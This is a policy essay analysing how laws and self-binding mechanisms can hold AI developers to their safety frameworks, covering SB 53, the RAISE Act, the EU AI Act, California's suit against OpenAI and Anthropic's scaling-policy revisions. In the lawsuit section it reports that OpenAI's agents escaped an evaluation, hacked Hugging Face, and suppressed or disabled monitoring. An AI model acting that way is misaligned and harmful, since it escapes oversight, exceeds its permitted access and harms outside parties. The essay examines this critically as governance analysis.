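New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard regardless of the company's own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the act similar to SB 53.

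New York is still stricter in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. As in California, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to reject a developer's reading. But an office that follows the same few companies every year could question a reading before anyone was harmed, and would notice if a company interpreted the same words differently for its next model.

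Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits. An auditor must decide what an ambiguous commitment means before judging whether the company kept it, so the audit provides an outside interpretation without a lawsuit. That interpretation is less independent if the company writes the list of controls that the auditor checks, and an annual audit would come after many of the releases it covers. If the state brought a case, a court, rather than the auditor, would make the final decision about what the commitment meant.

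AB 1405, a 2026 California measure, sets up a state register of AI auditors, so a careless auditor would risk losing its registered status. The register does not settle what an ambiguous commitment means, so the developer's reading stands until an auditor or court rejects it.

Under the original, more ambitious version of SB 813, state-approved private organisations would have certified developers against standards the organisations wrote themselves. Certification would have given a developer a defence if people sued it over harm from its models. The certifier's reading would have carried more weight than the developer's, and could have limited what a court could do. That would be an improvement only if developers could not pick a lenient certifier.

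Members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Such an audit could reveal a weak safeguard, but it would not necessarily examine whether the company had interpreted its own threshold fairly.

### Why does the European approach differ?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one accepted way to meet that duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the act and show its compliance another way.

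Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework and share it with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. With the same 64% chance as before, the expected penalty would be $960 million, enough to make the $500 million reading unprofitable.

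More importantly, the legal duty has sources beyond the developer's text. If a narrow reading of a framework left a systemic risk uncontrolled, the Commission could object even if the wording supported that reading. Its decision would stand unless the developer persuaded the EU's courts to overturn it. We think this design is better for ambiguous commitments, provided the AI Office has enough expert staff to disagree with a developer. As far as we can tell, the office has not yet publicly overruled a threshold finding.

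| | What the law adds to a published framework | Whose reading holds at first | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Duty to follow it and describe compliance truthfully | Developer | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York, RAISE Act | Faster incident reports and a supervising office | Developer, under the office's supervision | Court, if the attorney general sues |
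| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Developer, until the auditor reports | Court, in an enforcement case |
| California, AB 1405 | Register of auditors | Developer | Court; the register itself decides nothing |
| California, SB 813 as first proposed | Certification by private organisations | Certifier | Court, within the limits of the defence |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Separate duty to reduce systemic risk | Developer | Commission, subject to the EU's courts |

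### What does California accuse OpenAI of?

The first major lawsuit over a developer's safety promises uses older and broader laws than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

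The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

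In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value, as IBTimes UK explains. The claim does not depend on any promise, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by publishing a vaguer framework.

OpenAI acknowledges that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it admitted in August that its monitoring had gaps. But no court has found that its assurances were misleading, that it knew its safeguards were inadequate or that its testing was a public nuisance. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

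SB 53 is not one of the two legal bases in the complaint. It could still enter the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Bonta may have preferred the older law because a claim under SB 53 would raise difficult questions about what OpenAI's framework covered. For example, the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards applies to large-scale internal deployment, but the agents escaped from an evaluation.

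A claim that OpenAI misled the public avoids much of that argument. California courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive an ordinary member of the public, so the public's likely reading counts, and what the company privately meant matters much less. This test could also matter to a company that advertises a commitment prominently and puts the exception in a footnote, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

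The state wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total could be much larger if the court counts each misleading communication separately. Courts counted violations this way in a case under the state's consumer protection laws over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. In 2022, a California appeals court reduced the company's penalties from about $344 million to about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

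Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. His point about other labs has some force, since Hindustan Times notes that other companies have also disclosed escapes. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading, and improvements made after July cannot show that the earlier statements were true.

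The case had made little progress by late November. Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but he announced no new step. If the state wins the order it seeks, a judge will have to approve specific testing requirements, and those will bind OpenAI whatever its framework says.

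### Do companies respond by promising less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones, as the threat of shareholder lawsuits does. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not set a minimum level of detail. A developer can therefore replace a named test with "appropriate evaluations", publish its justification, and face less legal risk from then on.

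The record so far does not show that SB 53 made companies' commitments less specific. Anthropic's policy became much less specific in February 2026, the month after the act took effect. But Anthropic had abandoned pre-specified tests in October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and Karnofsky's account of the 2026 rewrite focuses on the downsides of a pause. Google DeepMind dropped the names of its internal councils in September 2025, also before the act took effect. These companies had other reasons to want flexibility, and there have been too few revisions to distinguish the effect of those reasons from that of fear of the law.

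A developer can make a commitment clearer without making it stricter. OpenAI has promised to spell out that its misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. This would end the ambiguity by writing into the text the narrower reading that its critics rejected.

There is better evidence for a different response: keeping the legal duties in a separate document. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

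Keeping a voluntary policy separate from legal duties lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it falls short, and change the policy as it learns. If every sentence were enforceable, lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones. The separation is also one reason SB 53 is a poor explanation for the vaguer policy of February 2026, since Anthropic had already put its legal duties elsewhere.

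Most public argument about Anthropic's commitments concerns its voluntary policy, which the state may be unable to enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in that policy, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote when marginal risk plays a major role, it could argue that it had not broken its legal framework. An employee who reported the breach might then lose SB 53's protection for reporting violations.

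That argument might not succeed. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could argue that this describes the Responsible Scaling Policy whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the voluntary policy while ignoring it. We think having two documents is acceptable if the company clearly marks which promises appear in both. Otherwise, readers may mistake a voluntary promise for a binding one.

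### Can companies decide what compliance means?

Even precise legal duties can weaken if the companies they cover influence what judges and regulators accept as compliance. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that this happened with American employment law. Congress banned discrimination in 1964 without specifying what employers had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted visible measures such as written policies and grievance procedures as evidence of compliance. Courts later came to accept them too, often without asking whether they worked.

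*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' own structures, such as grievance procedures. Deference was most likely where plaintiffs had little power and where the legal theory required a judge to assess something about the organisation that could not be directly observed. Published opinions leave out the many disputes that end in settlement, and an employer with a good grievance procedure may deserve some credit for it. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a court will examine how well a procedure works just because the law allows it to.

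Safety frameworks fit the second condition closely. A judge cannot observe whether a model could double the pace of AI research, but he or she can easily see that the company has a board committee, an internal review team and an outside auditor. The signatories of the White House accord promised these structures. Pusateri also pointed to reports and a new framework in replying to the California lawsuit. These may be real improvements, but a court that treated them as sufficient would be accepting the company's account of what safe testing requires.

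The first condition, however, suggests less deference. Edelman and colleagues studied cases in which many plaintiffs were individual workers, while a developer accused under SB 53 would face a state attorney general with subpoena powers. Bonta has shown little deference so far. In his complaint, he calls OpenAI's statements about the attack "self-serving" and argues that its monitoring failed in practice, though the judge may not agree.

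Companies can also influence compliance earlier, when legislators write the rules. SB 53 requires much the same document that developers had published voluntarily since 2023. In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

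By then OpenAI had adopted similar measures, at what it called "great cost". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a law could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but the protections might also be necessary. We agree that both can be true. The attack showed that monitoring during tests matters, so California should not reject the idea just because OpenAI benefits from it. The legislature should be more careful about letting OpenAI's current system define adequate monitoring.

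### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel compared sites that had committed to this self-policing with similar sites that had not, to see whether the commitment improved compliance.

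The study found that sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the sites had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Regulators did not assign inspections at random, and may have watched some sites closely for reasons that also affected the sites' behaviour, so the study does not prove that more surveillance would produce the same improvement everywhere.

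The finding about surveillance counts against relying on SB 53 alone. California's attorney general can investigate after an incident, but nobody routinely inspects how a developer applies its framework. Oversight by New York's supervising office and the EU's AI Office is closer to the conditions in which factories kept their promises. But an official who visits an AI developer may find only a disputed judgement about what a model can do, whereas a factory inspector can compare emissions with a legal limit.

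The finding about threats is harder to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks before any law required one, which is a good sign by this evidence. A company that publishes a framework only because SB 53 forces it to may be less inclined to follow it. Regulators with few staff would do better to inspect such companies, and developers that have already broken a commitment, more often than others.

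## How can a developer bind its own later decisions?

A developer can usually rewrite its own framework, even where the law makes it follow that framework. If it wants people to rely on a promise, it has to make the promise hard to take back. This is self-binding, which means arranging in advance that going back on the promise will be difficult, visible or damaging to the developer.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can benefit from having fewer options, because a promise is worth more to others if the person who made it cannot easily escape it. He gave the example of a company's "right" to be sued, which helps the company because nobody would lend to it if it could ignore its debts.

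*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, takes its example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. The plan worked because the crew had wax in their ears. Similarly, the people who hold an AI developer to its promise should not be people who would gain from releasing it from that promise.

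Elster later doubted that groups can bind themselves as a person can. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as political opponents or later majorities, and that a society may have nobody outside it to enforce the limits it sets itself. Both doubts apply to AI developers. The staff who write a strict safety policy may be trying to bind executives who never felt they had promised anything. And if a board can repeal a promise by a simple vote, only the company itself is enforcing that promise. But a company, unlike a whole society, can give outsiders the power to enforce its promises.

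### What does each tool cost to undo?

The table lists the main tools, what a developer must do to escape each one, and how Anthropic has used it.

| Tool | What escape requires | Anthropic's use |
|---|---|---|
| Precise tests fixed in advance | Amending the text | Dropped in October 2024 |
| A default that applies unless the developer shows safety | Convincing whoever judges the evidence | Led to stronger weapons protections in May 2025 |
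| Notice and delay before amendments | Waiting while critics respond | No waiting period |
| Outside consent to amendments | Persuading people who don't work for the company | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives advice but cannot block a change |
| Published reasons | Explaining the change and accepting embarrassment | A changelog |
| A contract with a reviewer | Getting the reviewer's agreement, breaking the contract or letting it expire | Agreed terms for METR's embedded staff |
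| Money at stake | Paying | None known |

Precise tests are easy to check but can require more than the science allows. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It then removed the number from the policy.

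A default is stronger because it still applies when the evidence is missing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A default binds the company for as long as it is in that zone, which could be years. That is tolerable if the default calls for better classifiers, but very expensive if it calls for a pause.

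Of the tools Anthropic doesn't use, advance notice of changes is the easiest to adopt. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its commitments on or before the day it takes effect. With 90 days' notice, the February 2026 rewrite would have been public in November 2025, and outsiders could have objected while the old promise still applied.

A developer's board cannot cancel a contract just by voting to. If a contract gave a reviewer the right to examine every threshold finding for three years, that right would survive a change to the developer's safety policy. The developer and the reviewer could still agree to end the contract early, and a reviewer who hoped for more work from the developer might not object.

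As far as we can tell, no developer has staked money on keeping a safety commitment. A developer could do this by depositing a sum with an independent trustee, who would give the money to charity if a neutral panel found a breach. In the earlier illustration, a generous reading earned $500 million, and under the strongest scrutiny there was a 64% chance that a judge would see the evidence and reject that reading. The deposit would have to exceed about $781 million ($500 million divided by 0.64) to make the reading unprofitable. A large developer could afford this, but it would have a strong reason to fight every finding and could lose the money over an honest mistake.

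### How did Anthropic's promise to pause change?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and gave the exception for dangerous competition in a footnote.

METR's original 2023 proposal for safety frameworks, which Karnofsky helped develop, included a similar exception. A company could go ahead if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its development was no longer safe.

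Anthropic has not announced any use of its exception. It amended the policy instead, which did not require it to declare anything unsafe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old text until the company needed the exception, but thought staff would then be following two incompatible plans. He also doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone in the current political climate. Other developers might instead learn that they could drop an inconvenient promise without consequences.

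Anthropic had already loosened two commitments in 2025, each shortly before it would have become demanding. In March, it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May, the month it switched on stronger protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, arguing in May that the weapons risk came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but an outsider would have found it more convincing if Anthropic had said it a year earlier.

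Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went much further by removing the general duty to pause and moving protection against theft by state-backed attackers into the recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the existing safeguards, the anonymous reporting channel, the annual check of procedures and the rule that the board approves amendments.

Anthropic replaced the old promises with two documents. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets target dates for public goals that the company calls "not hard commitments". The second is a risk report, which the company must publish every three to six months. It promises to keep its later practice in line with the safeguards each report describes, or to track and report noteworthy departures. This is a clever form of self-binding because a company can't find its own current practice unachievable, but the only penalty for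 departing from that practice is having to explain why.

Anthropic also retains a limited commitment to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It must also delay if every rival at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

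These conditions reverse the old default. As GovAI notes, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic is therefore no longer bound to the stricter safeguards when it is unsure about its rivals. This matters because it expects to often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. Karnofsky, however, thinks these clauses have little upside or downside.

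### What has changed since version 3.0?

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the two delay clauses do not cover. This statement of intent is reassuring, but Anthropic could keep the promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

The July amendment had more effect because it narrowed the automated-research threshold. Suppose AI tools kept AI progress at its earlier pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, which could have met the threshold under the April wording. In July, Anthropic specified that this case does not meet it, because a steady overall pace may continue without leading to a runaway acceleration.

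That reasoning is sensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress. But the change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR later thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold. We have no evidence that Anthropic timed the change to avoid the old wording. A notice period would have removed that suspicion, because the old wording would still have applied.

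The same amendment cut the group of employees who must be able to read a completely unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Fewer people can therefore notice if a crucial argument is weak. Anthropic was growing quickly and had good reason to protect sensitive information, and other cleared staff still receive a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic's board must approve each amendment after consulting the Trust, but the changelog does not record a board vote or the Trust's advice, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected. Publishing the Trust's advice with each amendment would take little effort and would make it harder for the board to ignore that advice.

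### Do achievable goals work better than hard promises?

Karnofsky argues that a promise the company cannot keep does more harm than good. He thinks the old commitments distorted threshold findings and left security teams with two bad options: long shots that would probably waste effort, or small improvements made in the hope that the deadline would not arrive. He compares this with running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record.

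Karnofsky's best example of an effective public goal is protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. Many teams had to cooperate, including some that had other priorities or doubted the danger. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's protections became as strong as they did because the old policy made them a shared public goal. He thinks most of the policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to remain a strong incentive without the threat of a pause, though weaker than with it. But the old policy included that threat, so this example can't show how well a public goal works without it.

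Critics think the new policy gives outsiders too little to rely on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument, but it also decides what counts as one. He credits the regular risk reports, the roadmap and the approvals required for major advances, but thinks the plans are unlikely to constrain Anthropic much beyond what it already believes is right.

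Part of the objection is that a promise is most useful when keeping it has become inconvenient, so a promise that a company revises at that point gives no assurance. Karnofsky accepts the concern about motivated reasoning as "fair as far as it goes", but replies that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not hard to change any policy at all. We agree with that aim, but a company racing its competitors is badly placed to judge its own reasons.

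GovAI's researchers accept the rewrite on balance. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they already doubted that the company would pause. They would have liked more commitments that did not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability level.

#### Did Anthropic meet its goals?

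Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to five goals it set in February 2026. All the outcomes are the company's own assessments.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data, to help detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
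| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Considered complete by 8 July |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. It was difficult, and Anthropic had decided in advance how it would judge success. Anthropic compared an automated system with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. No outsider has confirmed the result, and Anthropic has not yet published the details.

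The Constitution goal went less well. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely running a check of its training data, which was reasonable because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But its roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, even though Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

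Anthropic also postponed one deadline, for the first phase of a project on extremely secure computing. Ten days before the phase was due on 15 May, the company moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It later reported that it had broadly achieved the goal, though it had not focused on the physical security measures in the original plan. Karnofsky would see this as the flexibility that a roadmap is supposed to allow, while a critic would say that Anthropic moved the deadline as soon as it became inconvenient. Only Anthropic could judge whether the broader improvements were more valuable, though they may well have been.

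One of Anthropic's new goals is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. This goal is almost impossible to fail because either document would meet it.

The record suggests that Anthropic takes the roadmap seriously. It does not show that the goals caused the work, because the company might have done much of it anyway. It also can't settle the argument with the critics, because none of these five goals required the company to delay a model.

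#### Holding back without a promise

Anthropic has since held back models anyway. By the end of November 2026, it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next model until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei called the delays costly. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

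Anthropic's delays count against the prediction that a company without a binding promise would never stop. But Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and the delays show only that Anthropic was willing this time. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes does not.

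Amodei also announced a more precise rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on future models. If each new model needs help from the one before, this allows at most about 26 generations a year, however fast the research becomes. METR's staff inside the company could check the dates. But Amodei announced the rule in an essay and could withdraw it the same way. If the rule were in the safety policy, the board would at least have to approve any change.

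We think Karnofsky is right that a company should be careful about promising a particular safeguard years in advance. His argument is much weaker against committing to procedures, such as a notice period, the Trust's consent to amendments and a review before each major release. These do not depend on predicting the technology, so they are less likely to become pointless. Karnofsky has also written a private document about when a unilateral pause would be right. If Anthropic adopted a similar document and gave the Trust a copy, the trustees would at least know when the company had departed from its earlier judgement.

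### What happens when a vague clause becomes precise?

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is a good clause to try this on. The table compares a simplified version of its April 2026 wording with a stricter version we made up.

| Part | April 2026 wording, simplified | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a major reason | Over six months, the average score on ten named benchmarks rises at least twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 |
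| Default | None; Anthropic must determine that its models have crossed the threshold | The threshold counts as crossed if the 95% confidence interval includes a doubling, or if the company does not report a figure within 30 days |
| Judge | Anthropic | A reviewer whom the Trust appoints for three years |
| Amendments | The board approves them after consulting the Trust | They need 90 days' notice and the Trust's consent, and do not apply to models already in training |

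Suppose crossing the threshold triggers a full outside review. The stricter clause would have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and METR in 2026. Anthropic's index showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the ten benchmarks had given the same figures, the interval would have included a doubling, so the threshold would have counted as crossed without anyone having to decide what was "plausible". Anthropic could not have changed the clause quickly, because an amendment published on 8 July would have taken effect no earlier than 6 October.

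But the stricter clause can also fail badly. Suppose the average score on the ten benchmarks used to rise by 20 points a year. Models then come close to full marks on seven of them, so those scores can hardly rise. On the other three, scores start rising by 60 points a year, three times the old pace, because AI is now doing much of the research. The average then rises by only (3 × 60) ÷ 10 = 18 points a year, or 0.9 times the earlier pace. If the confidence interval is narrow, the threshold counts as not crossed under the clause, even though the danger the clause was written for has arrived.

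Staff might see the problem immediately and propose harder benchmarks. But the amendment rule, which was meant to stop the company from weakening its promise, would also delay this stronger version by 90 days and keep the new tests from applying to the model already in training.

One remedy is to let stricter changes take effect at once and require notice and consent only for looser ones. The reviewer could also be allowed to declare the threshold crossed when the test has missed something, but not to overrule a test result that shows it was crossed. That comes close to what Karnofsky wants, a policy that is hard to change for bad reasons but not for good ones. The reviewer should also decide which changes are stricter, since management would be tempted to call every change stricter. That decision would take judgment, because a new set of benchmarks could be harder in some areas and easier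 in others.

A one-way rule will also cause more false alarms. If Anthropic bought several times as many chips, scores could rise twice as fast with little help from automation, and the clause would trigger an unnecessary review. That might take a few weeks of staff time. But if the clause required a pause of several years, the company would have a strong reason to fight the finding, replace the reviewer or abandon the clause.
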